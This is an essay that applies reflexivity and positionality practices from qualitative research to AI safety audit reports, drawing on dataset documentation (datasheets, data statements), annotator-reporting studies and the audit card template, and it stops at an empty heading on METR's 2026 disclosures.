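# Reflexivity in AI Safety Audit Reports: What Positionality Practices from Qualitative Research Offer

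## What reflexivity is and what an AI safety audit report is

Reflexivity is the practice of examining, throughout a study, how the researchers shape its findings. It comes from qualitative research, the branch of social and health science that relies more on interviews, observation and documents than on counts. Qualitative researchers choose the questions, decide which answers matter and interpret them, and other researchers might do any of this differently. An AI safety audit report is the published account of a test or investigation of whether an AI model is dangerous. Auditors also choose questions and interpret answers, though software does part of the work, and their conclusion can affect whether a company releases the model.

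### Reflexivity and positionality

Definitions of reflexivity vary. In *A practical guide to reflexivity in qualitative research*, Olmos-Vega, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2022) combined several of them, defining reflexivity as a set of continuous, collaborative practices by which researchers critique and evaluate how their subjectivity and context influence the research. Under this definition, a paragraph added just before submission is not enough, and reflexivity is a job for the whole team rather than a private matter for each researcher.

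Positionality is a narrower idea than reflexivity. It means where a researcher stands in relation to the thing studied, including their background, training, beliefs, employer and interests. *Identity, positionality and reflexivity* (Wilson, Janes and Williams, 2022) describes positionality as stating one's position and the assumptions that come with it, and reflexivity as questioning those assumptions and finding ways to deal with them. Wilson, a paramedic, was writing a doctorate on whether ambulance crews get feedback about their patients. Wilson began it convinced that such feedback improves care, and that conviction was part of Wilson's position. To address it reflexively, Wilson kept a diary of decisions during the literature review, had a supervisor criticise the interviewing, sent the protocol for the quantitative studies to outside reviewers, and drew attention in the write-up to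 findings that diverged.

Wilson and colleagues hold that a researcher's position also shapes quantitative work, which is relevant here because most AI evaluations end in a score. Part of Wilson's doctorate was quantitative, and Wilson's position influenced the choice to collect data through several short electronic diary entries instead of one long survey.

Olmos-Vega and colleagues divide reflexivity into four overlapping kinds, following the psychologist Russell Walsh. They illustrate each with examples from a study Olmos-Vega led in a Bogotá hospital on how trainee anaesthetists and their supervisors reach a shared understanding of how to treat a patient. Olmos-Vega was a supervisor in the same department.

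- Personal reflexivity concerns the researcher's own expectations and experience. Olmos-Vega's experience of supervising led the team to study the pair of supervisor and trainee, and not the wider group of staff around the trainee.
- Interpersonal reflexivity concerns relationships and power among the people involved. Trainees who disliked Olmos-Vega's style of supervision might have stayed out of the study, and those who joined might have been polite.
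- Methodological reflexivity concerns the choice of methods and what each choice shuts out. One co-author wanted a theory that gives weight to rooms, objects and protocols; after long discussion the team kept a theory centred on the relationship between people, and had to reckon with what it would miss.
- Contextual reflexivity concerns the setting, and the effect of the study on it. The department had close one-to-one supervision and a fairly flat hierarchy, so its results might not travel, and once the observation began colleagues started asking Olmos-Vega for the right way to supervise.

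Qualitative researchers don't have a finished procedure for reflexivity that other fields could adopt. Olmos-Vega and colleagues complain that most qualitative publications handle reflexivity poorly, often in one short paragraph of affiliations and research interests. Salet, Gelissen and colleagues (2025), in *Good, bad, different or something else*, coded 111 articles about quality in qualitative research. They found reflexivity among the recurring themes but concluded that the values these articles share have yet to become common practices.

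### Bias to control, or a resource to use

Researchers also disagree about what reflexivity is for. The older view is that it controls bias. In the purest form of this view, researchers try to set aside every prior theory and opinion before encountering the data, which phenomenologists call bracketing. Olmos-Vega and colleagues, like most qualitative researchers now, reject this aim because they think it is impossible. They object less to researchers explaining their influence so that others can judge whether the findings would hold up elsewhere, but they worry that such explanations turn into apologies. They see a researcher's position as a resource. Someone who has done the job under study notices things that a stranger would miss, and should make use of that.

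Published studies show both attitudes. In *Community voices on health, wellness, and engagement*, the leader of a university outreach programme was studying that same programme, and to control bias had five other people conduct the interviews from a common question guide. The leader acknowledged that this had limits, since the five interviewers also belonged to the programme. In *The complexities of joy*, an interview study of British adults, the first author had worked in education and psychotherapy and believed in advance that joy matters to resilience, but by contrast treated this background as enriching the interpretation.

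The case closest to AI is a Danish study, *It Doesn't Look Like Work, but it Works*, which examines a training programme for psychiatric staff. The psychologist who led the research had also designed the programme and served as its lead trainer. The paper names the advantages of this double role (competence in the setting and access to what happens backstage) and its dangers (over-identification with the programme and staff saying what the trainer would like to hear). To limit the dangers, the psychologist told staff that the study had nothing to do with their job evaluations and encouraged them to be critical. A company that tests its own AI model is in much the same position, because it knows the model better than anyone else and has a stake in the result.

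Bias control seems the natural default for a safety audit. If a report concludes that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, the reader wants that to be true no matter who ran the test. The resource view also applies. Finding out what a model can do for an attacker takes people who know how attackers work, and a team without them may report a reassuring result only because it is inexperienced. So a reader has reason to ask about evaluators' expertise as well as their conflicts of interest. The same fact about an evaluator, such as years spent at the developer, can be relevant to both.

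### Strong objectivity and Bourdieu's three biases

Two of the theorists most associated with reflexivity thought that science becomes more objective when it studies the scientists too. People often suspect the opposite, that reflexivity leads to relativism, because if every finding depends on who found it, there seems to be no reason to believe any of them.

The philosopher Sandra Harding called this strong objectivity. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) argues that the people who produce knowledge belong on "the same critical, causal plane" as the things they study, because beliefs that nearly everyone in a culture holds act as evidence at every stage of research. These beliefs affect which problems researchers select, how they form hypotheses and design studies, how they collect and sort data, when they decide to stop, and how they report. Ordinary scientific checks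 are good at catching values on which qualified researchers differ but bad at catching values they all share, since nobody present has cause to object. These checks also start late, because they apply to the testing of a hypothesis and not to the earlier choice of problem.

Harding goes further, and many readers will disagree with her. She argues that a fully critical study of a scientific community is possible only from the perspective of people whom that community has marginalized, and that values that advance democracy have tended to make beliefs less distorted. Readers can doubt both claims and still accept the diagnosis. If a group of AI evaluators trained in the same few places and share a view of which dangers are serious, they could check one another's statistics indefinitely without anyone questioning that view.

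The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whose book *Homo Academicus* used the methods of sociology to study French professors, named three sources of bias, which Susen (2016) describes in *The Sociological Challenge of Reflexivity in Bourdieusian Thought*. The first is the researcher's social position, including class, gender, ethnicity and age. The second is the researcher's place in the academic field, where scholars compete for resources, influence and status. The third is the scholar's supposed distance from the world, which tempts intellectuals to treat life as a spectacle to interpret rather than as practical problems that people have to solve. According to Wacquant (1990), in *Sociology as Socioanalysis*, Bourdieu cared less about the individual's private history than about the academic field and scholarly distance. Wacquant also quotes his summary of the purpose: "Reflexivity is a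 tool for more science, not less."

Bourdieu wanted whole fields to practise reflexivity together, but researchers often tell their life story instead. In *Reflexivity, Relationism, & Research*, Maton (2003) describes a conference speaker on the history of history teaching who said that reflexivity required an account of the speaker's own teacher training and years in the classroom, but never explained how any of it related to the findings. Maton remarks that by that standard he might as well disclose his height, his football team and his two cats. He doubts that Bourdieu's followers avoid the problem, since they tend to illustrate a collective method with one man's analysis of his own surroundings. Maton's complaint can be turned into a test for any disclosure, in sociology or in AI, of whether it helps the reader judge the claim.

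### Who tests frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count models that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art. They use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous work by third parties with deep access to the company's unpublished information. Common usage is looser. In the broad sense, an audit report is the published account of any safety evaluation or audit, whether the developer or an outsider did the work.

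Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's behaviour and risks. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models, and their tests before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models too.

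None of these groups assesses a model from a neutral position. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest inside developers, where safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Outsiders may be free of that conflict but often lack the access they need, and a developer that grants access to non-public information can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues also write from a position, since their author list includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that could expect more work if the paper's proposals succeeded. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, but readers would want to know it, and the paper prints the affiliations on its first page.

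### From a threat to a conclusion

An evaluation involves a series of decisions, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide to most of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests of what a model can do. Other kinds of evaluation add complications, but the order of decisions is similar.

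Someone first decides what the evaluation is for, which in safety work means choosing a threat. This choice "shapes every decision that follows," according to the guide, and there are many options. Brundage and colleagues list four families of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and diffuse social effects such as addiction to AI. A team that spends its budget on cyberattacks will have nothing to report about addiction, and a reader who sees a clean result may not notice that addiction was not tested. This choice is Harding's selection of problems, and no statistical check on the later stages can correct for it.

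Next the evaluators turn the threat into something they can measure. They define the capability precisely, say what they are leaving out, and choose tasks to represent the capability. "Able to help with a cyberattack" might become a set of exercises with known answers. The Network warns that automation can lead evaluators to test what a machine can score instead of what they wanted to know. It also asks them to keep test conditions as close as practical to real use. An exam question that replaces a practical task because it is easier to mark is a fairly exact counterpart to Bourdieu's scholarly distance.

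The next step is elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort used to draw out a model's best performance. With too little elicitation, evaluators underestimate the model, but if they tune the set-up too closely to the test, the score means little elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which calls for the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, meaning the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Even then, the developer regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world. If every result is a lower bound, evaluators stop because they choose to or because they run out of time or money. Their expectations can influence that decision without any dishonesty. A team that believes a model is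 dangerous may treat a low score as a sign that its prompts need work, while a team that believes the model is safe may accept the same score. It therefore helps that the Network tells evaluators who refine a test as they go to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results, a practice familiar to qualitative researchers.

A second AI model often does the grading, but someone still has to decide what counts as success, and the choice of grader can change the result. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) examined whether models hold back from a firm answer when a medical question lacks the facts to support one. On open-ended questions, GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety when it graded itself and near the bottom when models from other companies graded it. A report that gave only the self-graded rank would have been accurate but badly misleading. The AI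 graders were also more generous than doctors on a subsample that both had marked.

Finally, someone interprets the result. The Network's guide leaves this step out. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes analysis and reporting as the final stage in draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. But no procedure can settle how much risk is acceptable. In the medical study, for example, models over-committed in one in twelve to one in three cases, depending on the model, the type of question and the grader. The researchers declined to say whether that was good enough because they had set no threshold beforehand. Before a developer releases a model, someone has to decide whether one in twelve is tolerable, and readers of the audit report receive that decision as a finding. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely includes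 the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough to tell whether anyone softened or withheld bad news.

*Invisible Agency in the Search for Healing*, an interview study of patients with slow-healing wounds, explains in a few sentences who did the research and how their background might have affected it. The first author conducted most of the interviews and led the analysis. This person was an insider in primary healthcare with experience of treating wounds, and that familiarity brought a risk of overlooking whatever seemed routine. Interview researchers usually tell their readers, at least briefly, who interpreted the data. This would be harder to do for a frontier evaluation, where data collection and analysis may be divided among several teams, more than one organisation and a grading model. What would evaluators need to tell the reader of an audit report?

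## How dataset documentation records the people who made the data

AI researchers have already faced a version of this question with datasets. A dataset is a collection of examples used to train or test a model. Someone chooses the examples, and often other people, called annotators, label them, for instance by marking a message as abusive. Other people might have chosen and labelled the examples differently. In 2018 two groups of researchers proposed standard documents to accompany every dataset, and both included questions about the people who made it. Researchers now have enough experience with such documents to see which questions people answer.

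### Datasheets

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) based *Datasheets for Datasets* on a practice in electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet is a list of questions for a dataset's creators, ordered by the stages of the dataset's life: the reasons for making it, composition, collection, labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance.

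Only a few of the questions concern the people who did the work. Creators state which team made the dataset, on whose behalf, and who funded it, including the grant number. They also state who collected the data (students, crowdworkers or contractors, for example), how much those people were paid, and whether an ethics board reviewed the work. On labelling, Gebru and colleagues ask what the creators did to the data, whether they kept the raw version and whether the software is available, but not who did the labelling.

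Gebru and colleagues wanted the datasheet questions to help dataset creators as much as readers. They told creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, when plans could still change. They also opposed automating the process, because a program that fills in the form would let creators skip thinking through their answers, and that thinking is close to what qualitative researchers mean by reflexivity.

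Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical considerations in an early draft, so the researchers spread its questions among the stages of the work. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also stopped asking dataset creators directly whether they had complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead. Anyone designing a disclosure form for AI companies could learn from these changes. Gebru and colleagues still expected teams to write datasheets only if the task fitted their existing routines, and they warned that a datasheet could expose a company to legal risk.

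Published answers can be very short. *Empathic Conversations* (2022) presents a dataset for training models to seem more empathetic. When asked which team created it and for whom, its creators replied that they had collected the data at the University of Pennsylvania. They were more specific about funding, naming a Microsoft Research grant and the person who held it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) answers the question about who collected the data and how they were paid by saying that the authors were involved in generating the datasets. Most of that data is synthetic, so there may have been little to report, but the authors could have given the same answer if they had made hundreds of difficult judgments by hand.

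These gaps are hard for anyone who wasn't present to fill later, because the data alone doesn't show who did what. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) is a template for experts describing datasets they did not create. It drops the question about who collected the data and how much they were paid, because dataset publishers rarely give that information. It also drops all the questions on processing and labelling, for much the same reason.

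### Data statements

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed a document for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that works with human language. They wanted it to include much more detail about people, because software trained on one population's language often works badly for another population. They distinguished speakers, who produced the language; annotators, who labelled it; and curators, who chose what to include, for instance by writing search terms.

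Bender and Friedman ask for annotators' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, and training in linguistics or another relevant discipline. They reason that people's social position affects how they experience language, and therefore how they perceive what they are labelling. They ask for the same details about whoever developed the annotation guidelines. This matters because the guidelines determine much of what counts as abuse before any annotator sees a message. Bender and Friedman give curators no field of their own, mentioning them only as an example of what authors might put under "Other".

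"Data Statements for Natural Language Processing" includes two completed data statements as examples. One describes hate speech labels on about 19,000 tweets. Sixteen of the annotators were experts recruited for their understanding of intersectional feminism. They were 13 women and three men between 20 and 40. Twelve had Danish as their only native language, 11 gave their ethnicity as white European, and seven were middle class by income. Another 1,065 annotators were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The statement only outlines their countries of residence, mostly in Europe and the Americas, and adds that no further information is available.

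Information about the curators of the tweets is harder to find. They searched Twitter for contentious terms, some from feminist Facebook groups and some from the researchers' own intuition. Bender and Friedman point out that these terms clearly shaped the kinds of hate speech in the dataset. It would help to know something about these researchers, but the entry under "Other" is "N/A".

The second example is a collection of interviews with staff of the international tribunal for Rwanda. A commercial company made the first transcripts, which team members and students then checked. Bender and Friedman could describe the checkers but had no information about the company's transcribers. In both examples, the reader learns least about the large or outsourced workforce.

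Some gaps in the documentation are justified. If a dataset had three annotators, listing their ages, ethnicities and native languages might identify them. Bender and Friedman suggest giving ranges instead of exact values and asking annotators for permission to publish.

A revised version followed after a workshop in 2020. Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021), in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, put curators' names and affiliations at the top of the document. They list the data statement's authors separately, since these may be different people and readers should know who is responsible for what. Some of their general advice would also suit an audit report. They advise authors to state explicitly when information is missing, and to write the document even if it has gaps. They also recommend that someone from outside the project interview a team member,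 treating each heading as a question, to find out how much detail a reader needs.

### Who decides what a label means

Even a complete description of the annotators can mislead a reader about who shaped the data. *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang et al., 2021), a study of how companies produce labelled images, reports that annotators often have little say over the labels.

In 2019 the researchers spent several weeks at each of two companies that collect and label images for clients. Both deliberately hire people from marginalised groups. "Emérita", in Buenos Aires, employed young people living in slums. Most of its roughly 200 data workers worked four-hour shifts for the minimum wage. "Action Data", in Sofia, worked with refugees from the Middle East. It had three salaried employees and about 60 contractors, paid per picture or annotation. Both company names are pseudonyms.

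Miceli and colleagues watched the labelling, the training of new workers and the managers' dealings with clients. They also conducted thirty interviews, of which sixteen were long conversations with workers and managers, five at Emérita and eleven at Action Data. The other fourteen were shorter expert interviews: six with computer vision practitioners in Germany, Spain and the United States, four with managers at large data companies in Kenya, India and Iraq, and four at Emérita and Action Data about the influence of clients. The researchers acknowledge that they began the fieldwork with a different research question, and that their findings don't generalise to the whole industry.

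For example, a western European company that makes identity verification systems ordered pictures of diverse faces from Action Data and specified five ethnicities: Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. Action Data's founder thought it "very debatable" whether five categories could cover the people of the world, but clients' categories were not negotiable. Managers passed on the written instructions, and workers collected matching pictures.

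If Action Data had published a datasheet for those pictures, the datasheet would have accurately named contractors in Sofia as the collectors and given their pay per picture. A reader who wondered where the five ethnicities came from would have wrongly looked to those contractors. Miceli and colleagues argue that it is not enough to ask who created a dataset and what they earned. The answers leave out the hierarchy, in which workers in doubt trust their managers and managers do what the client ordered. Bender and Friedman's request for details about guideline developers would help only if a labelling company were free to describe its client's staff.

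Dataset documentation usually doesn't record the people who made the data, partly because of the first of four obstacles to documentation that Miceli and colleagues identify. Several organisations make a dataset together, and the most powerful of them largely decides what anyone may write down. Clients often treat details of their products as confidential, which discourages their suppliers from documenting the work. An intern auditing Action Data said the company might document its work more openly if customers demanded it, but had never heard of a customer doing so.

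The second obstacle is that people want documentation for different purposes. Companies keep clients' instructions so that they can train new staff, avoid repeating mistakes and prove that they did what the client asked. Emérita also used its project documentation to measure its workers' performance. A checker recorded the percentage of right and wrong labels and the name of whoever had made each mistake, even when the team had corrected it before the client noticed. A worker who has doubts about a category therefore has good reason not to record them there.

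Documentation also takes time that nobody has set aside. An engineer in Barcelona said that it was not in the schedule and that the company would not move a deadline for it. An analyst at Emérita gave the example of a client who buys eighty hours of work on a short project. If the team spends twenty of those hours on documentation, the project is no longer profitable.

Finally, people have to be able to find and understand what others wrote. Emérita had so many documents that the same objectives appeared in three places and staff could not tell whether anyone had recorded a given piece of information. Action Data also had many workers who did not read English well.

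Miceli and colleagues propose collective reflexivity as the remedy. They turn Bourdieu's three sources of bias into topics for everyone in the production chain to discuss. One is the workers' position relative to the client, including whether they could object to an instruction. Another is what computer vision researchers take for granted, such as that a photograph shows a person's race. The last is the habit of speaking about "raw data" and "ground truth labels" as though no one had produced them. They want the resulting document to pass between the companies involved, so that each can question the others. An annotator's private reflections would not achieve this, because the annotator did not choose the categories.

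Miceli and colleagues suggest four incentives for companies to keep this kind of documentation. It preserves knowledge when workers leave, helps clients and suppliers settle disputes about who asked for what, and lets developers trace the fault if the public criticises a model. Governments could also make documentation compulsory, although they worry that companies would treat a bare legal requirement as mere paperwork.

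The first two incentives are real, but a company can get most of the benefit from a much less candid record. It can archive every client instruction without recording that a worker thought one was wrong. The companies in the study were already doing roughly that. Miceli and colleagues had not yet tried their reflexive version in a working business, so it is uncertain whether a paying client would accept it.

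### What NLP researchers report

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured what researchers disclose about annotators in 1,603 papers from the main NLP conferences and a leading journal, published between 2018 and 2025. Because one paper can describe several annotation tasks with different people and instructions, they counted each task separately, for a total of 2,667.

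An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the papers and filled in a form with 26 categories for each task. To check the model's answers, the researchers coded 72 other tasks by hand and settled their disagreements. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model scored 0.61 against the final human codes, and pairs of human coders scored 0.59 against each other. Both scores are moderate, so the broad patterns are more reliable than the code for any single paper.

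Kunilovskaya and colleagues then gave each task a reporting score:

Score(t) = |Rₜ| / |Aₜ|

Here Aₜ is the set of items that apply to task t, and Rₜ is the set of those that the paper reports. Ten items apply to every task: the annotators' source, training, expertise, education, language proficiency and pay, the number of annotators, the number of examples they labelled, the guidelines, and any filtering of the results. Agreement between annotators counts only if more than one person labelled the same example. Age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation count only for tasks about subjective or social matters, such as hate speech. If a single student checks the grammar of some sentences, only the ten general items apply, and a paper that reports four of them scores 0.4.

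The score weights every item equally, so the number of sentences counts as much as the training of the people who read them. Oddly, authors who state that their annotators had no training receive the same code as authors who never mention training, although only the first group tells readers whether annotators were trained.

Authors usually describe the size and staffing of the job. They reported where the annotators came from in 90% of tasks, the number of items in 86%, and the annotators' expertise in 87%. The expertise figure includes 1,061 tasks that the model classed as needing no special knowledge. Without those, it falls to 47% of all tasks. Authors much less often report details that would help a reader judge the labels. They made their guidelines available in 34% of tasks, gave the annotators' language proficiency in 24%, and described training in 19%.

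The counts that Kunilovskaya and colleagues give for the two halves of the period show how the main items changed, as a share of all tasks:

| Item reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of annotators | 87% | 92% |
| Number of annotators | 49% | 68% |
| Pay, including unpaid work | 37% | 63% |
| Guidelines available | 20% | 40% |
| Language proficiency | 18% | 26% |
| Training | 13% | 21% |
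| Method of settling disagreements | 23% | 24% |
| Gender | 1% | 8% |
| Age | 1% | 7% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Most of these shares rose, but authors were hardly more likely to explain how they settled disagreements between annotators. Papers reported annotators' political orientation for 15 of the 2,667 tasks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite earlier findings that annotators' social and political attitudes affect how they label sexism, so the missing information probably matters for some of the other tasks. Overall, papers on socially sensitive subjects were no better documented than the rest.

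The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist for authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. Scores rose modestly that year, then grew more slowly than before the checklist. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement. They suggest that it may have formalised habits already spreading and helped bring the conferences to a similar level. Four years of data on either side are too few to determine the checklist's effect.

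Over the same years, the share of tasks that relied on crowdworkers fell from 47% to 25%, and the share with highly expert annotators rose from 19% to 37%. Researchers who pay for experts have good reason to mention it, so some of the improvement may come from having more impressive annotators to report rather than from greater openness.

Researchers who used annotators to build a dataset reported more about them throughout the period than researchers who used them to evaluate a model, which is the comparison most relevant to audits. Those evaluating models more often left out where the annotators came from, what they were paid, how they were trained and how their work was checked. Evaluations should have the fuller reporting, because the human judgments are often the result. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that authors may sometimes grade model outputs themselves without mentioning it.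 They also want equivalent reporting standards when an AI model does the labelling or grading, covering the exact version, the prompts and decision rules, the settings, and how the researchers validated it.

Good reporting can be short. In one paragraph of an appendix, Kunilovskaya and colleagues describe their own twelve annotators, who were two professors, two postdoctoral researchers, six doctoral students and two master's students. Five were women and seven were men, and they came from Italy, Germany, India, China and Russia. Each professor worked about ten hours, and each of the others about fifty. Few of the papers in the study disclose as much, although a data statement would also include ages, native languages and socioeconomic status. The paragraph records positionality, but it contains nothing on whether a group of academics might read vague descriptions of annotation more charitably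 than outsiders would. Addressing that question would take reflexivity, which no item in the score measures.

### Asking annotators to reflect as they label

Demographic fields hold the same answers whatever the annotator is labelling. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) used what they call reflexive annotating, asking annotators to explain during the task which parts of their background were affecting their judgment.

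Thirty crowdworkers recruited through the platform Prolific first listed their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a skin product. Afterwards they highlighted passages in each that seemed fair or unfair, linked each passage to one or more aspects of their identity, and wrote a brief explanation. Five later gave hour-long interviews.

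The participants drew on different parts of their identity for different texts. One Black woman tagged her gender when she objected to the job advertisement's reference to a male-dominated executive team, and her ethnicity when she objected to the skin advertisement. A data statement would record both her gender and her ethnicity, but not which one had mattered for each label. Some participants also noticed the limits of their own experience. One man, for example, admitted that he had difficulty relating to the experiences of ethnic minorities.

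Participants sometimes changed a judgment after reflecting. One described the job advertisement as "very fair", and later observed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual applicants. It is hard to know what caused the change, because everyone in the study both received the identity prompts and read the texts a second time, and the second reading alone might have been enough. The researchers had also filled the texts with cues about fairness and asked about ethnicity and gender before showing them, so people might think about their identity less readily when labelling ordinary material.

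Some participants did not cooperate fully. One participant's explanation was just the word "Women", and another wrote a comment that had nothing to do with fairness. Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as strategic withdrawal, meaning that participants chose not to put more effort or emotion into the task. That is plausible for people whose income depends on working quickly, but a very short answer looks the same whether its author is unwilling, confused or in a hurry. The researchers also report some performative engagement, or reflection for show. Sincere answers could also be inaccurate. For example, one participant wrote about people on low incomes but tagged the passage with her gender.

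Reflecting was also emotionally difficult for some participants. One white participant described feeling guilty about having had more opportunities, and another found it upsetting to return to childhood memories. Some worried about privacy. One was uncomfortable until reassured that Prolific would not share the data, though another found it easier to be open because the task was anonymous. Arzberger and colleagues warn that pseudonyms offer limited protection, since details that are harmless on their own can identify a person when combined.

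The method is also slow. Participants took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, or nearly £5 per person for two texts. That would be too expensive for a dataset of a million labels, and Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving reflexive annotating for cases where the stakes are high or the values are contested. It could be affordable for a safety evaluation that depends on a few dozen expert judgments.

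### What to expect in audit reports

If evaluators behave like dataset creators, they will report whatever is easy to look up and does them no harm, such as the organisation's name, the number of test questions, and the version of the model under test. They will probably mention expert graders too, because expertise makes a result more convincing. Funding is harder to predict, because a payment from the company whose model is under test is more awkward to disclose than a grant.

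Audit reports will probably have blanks where an answer depends on notes someone had to keep, or would expose a disagreement. They will seldom explain how graders trained, how graders settled disputes, or who wrote the definition of success. They will be vaguest about contractors, as Bender and Friedman had to be about crowdworkers and transcribers. Evaluators' expectations about how dangerous the model would be will likely be missing, since neither datasheets nor data statements have a field for them.

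These blanks have different causes and need different remedies. If nobody recorded how the graders trained, a form that evaluators read before they start would help. If the developer considers the instructions to graders confidential, a form will achieve little unless the contract also changes. Small teams have a privacy problem that large annotation projects do not, because a description such as "a virologist who used to work for the developer" may fit only one person. The simplest improvement is to adopt the rule that authors must say when information is missing and why, so that readers could tell whether it was withheld or overlooked.

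Audit reports may document the people involved better than datasets do, because there are far fewer of them, they get more scrutiny, and independent evaluators depend on their reputation for being trustworthy. But audits are evaluations, and NLP researchers documented their annotators less well when evaluating models than when building datasets. A typical report might identify the graders only as "domain experts" and omit who told them what a dangerous answer looks like.

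## What AI audit reports disclose about evaluators, their funding and their access

Most audit reports published up to early 2025 had gaps in what they disclosed about evaluators. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 reports and found that 12 described the evaluators' expertise but only three described their background. Only three gave any details about how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Since then, some developers have let outside evaluators work in their offices, and those evaluators have started to publish the conditions they work under.

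### Audit cards

An audit card is a structured description of who did an evaluation, how, and under what conditions. Evaluators can publish it on its own or add the same information to a system card. Staufer and colleagues also use "audit" in the broad sense, which includes a developer's tests of its own model.

The template draws on 25 papers. A search for work on AI auditing and evaluation found only eight relevant ones, and the rest cover transparency, test design and the social side of technology. Each paper received a score for how strongly it recommended each kind of disclosure: 2 for a central argument, 1 for a minor argument and 0 for no mention. The list of disclosures went through four versions, and interviews with practitioners led to further changes.

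Throughout the audit card, evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limitations of their work. The assumptions include which threats they had in mind and what they considered good performance. Stating these fully would already involve some reflexivity, since another team might have made different assumptions.

The template also has six features, listed here with their average scores across the 20 reports. Staufer and colleagues scored each report 2 for comprehensive information on a feature, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

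| Feature | What evaluators should report | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise, training, track record, perspectives represented, positionality | 0.75 |
| Evaluation scope | Version and parts of the system tested, threats considered, what would make the results obsolete | 1.25 |
| Methodology | Set-up of the test, why it measures the capability, how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
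| Access and resources | Level of access to the model, documents, computing power, time, funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest, pay, contract terms such as non-disclosure agreements | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Who reviewed the work, how to send corrections, definitions of key terms | 1.10 |

The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the evaluation, so a team could get full marks for disclosing that nobody reviewed its work and explaining why.

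Staufer and colleagues' checklist includes a question about evaluators' "social positionality", meaning their demographic information and cultural background. Evaluators may anonymise and aggregate these details to protect their privacy. The most important questions come first in each part of the checklist, and this one comes last in its part. Staufer and colleagues consider it especially relevant to user studies, where evaluators' backgrounds may affect how they interpret people's interactions with an AI model.

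An evaluator's employer and financial interests are also part of positionality in the wider sense, but the template puts them under integrity. Staufer and colleagues ask evaluators to describe any conflicts of interest, what they did to limit them, and whether performance-based pay might have biased the results. They do not otherwise ask evaluators to explain how their position affected the work. A team could therefore complete the whole card accurately without saying whether its members' backgrounds made any difference.

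The low scores mostly reflect missing information. Seventeen reports contained nothing on integrity, 13 contained nothing on access or resources, and no report got full marks for either. The three with some information on integrity mostly described contracts with people who took the tests for comparison with the model, and revealed little about the evaluators. Eighteen reports acknowledged limitations, usually in general terms, but only 12 stated any assumptions. None explained what would make its findings obsolete.

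All seven reports from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and government institutes) scored zero on integrity, below the average for the 20 reports. The only three reports that scored above zero were developers' own papers, one from Cohere and two from Google. The seven outside reports most needed to disclose who chose and paid their evaluators, because readers can't guess this as they can when a developer tests its own model.

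Disclosure also varied within a single company. Four Google DeepMind documents averaged 0.56, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.44 across the three principles and six features, which suggests that disclosure depends a good deal on the team writing the report.

Evaluators were under little official pressure to disclose more. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and developers' policies. Eight required or recommended reporting on integrity, and two on access and resources. None of the six developers' policies covered access and resources.

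Interviews by Staufer and colleagues help explain why reports disclose little about evaluators. They spoke to ten practitioners for about half an hour each, but excluded two whose interviews were off the record. One person who develops evaluations at an AI company said that reports often omit how evaluators were selected and trained because the writers lack time or think the technical details are enough to show quality. Several interviewees said that people in the field judge evaluators informally, by their past work and reputation. That may be adequate while there are few evaluators and most readers are specialists, but it doesn't help a legislator who has never heard of any of them.

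Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their survey's three-point scale is coarse, and they give no figure for how often two people scoring the same report would agree. The latest report they surveyed dates from February 2025, so the survey misses later changes in disclosure, which were considerable at least at METR. They also warn that fuller reporting takes time, which small organisations may not have, and that readers often can't verify what evaluators disclose.

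### What METR disclosed in 2026

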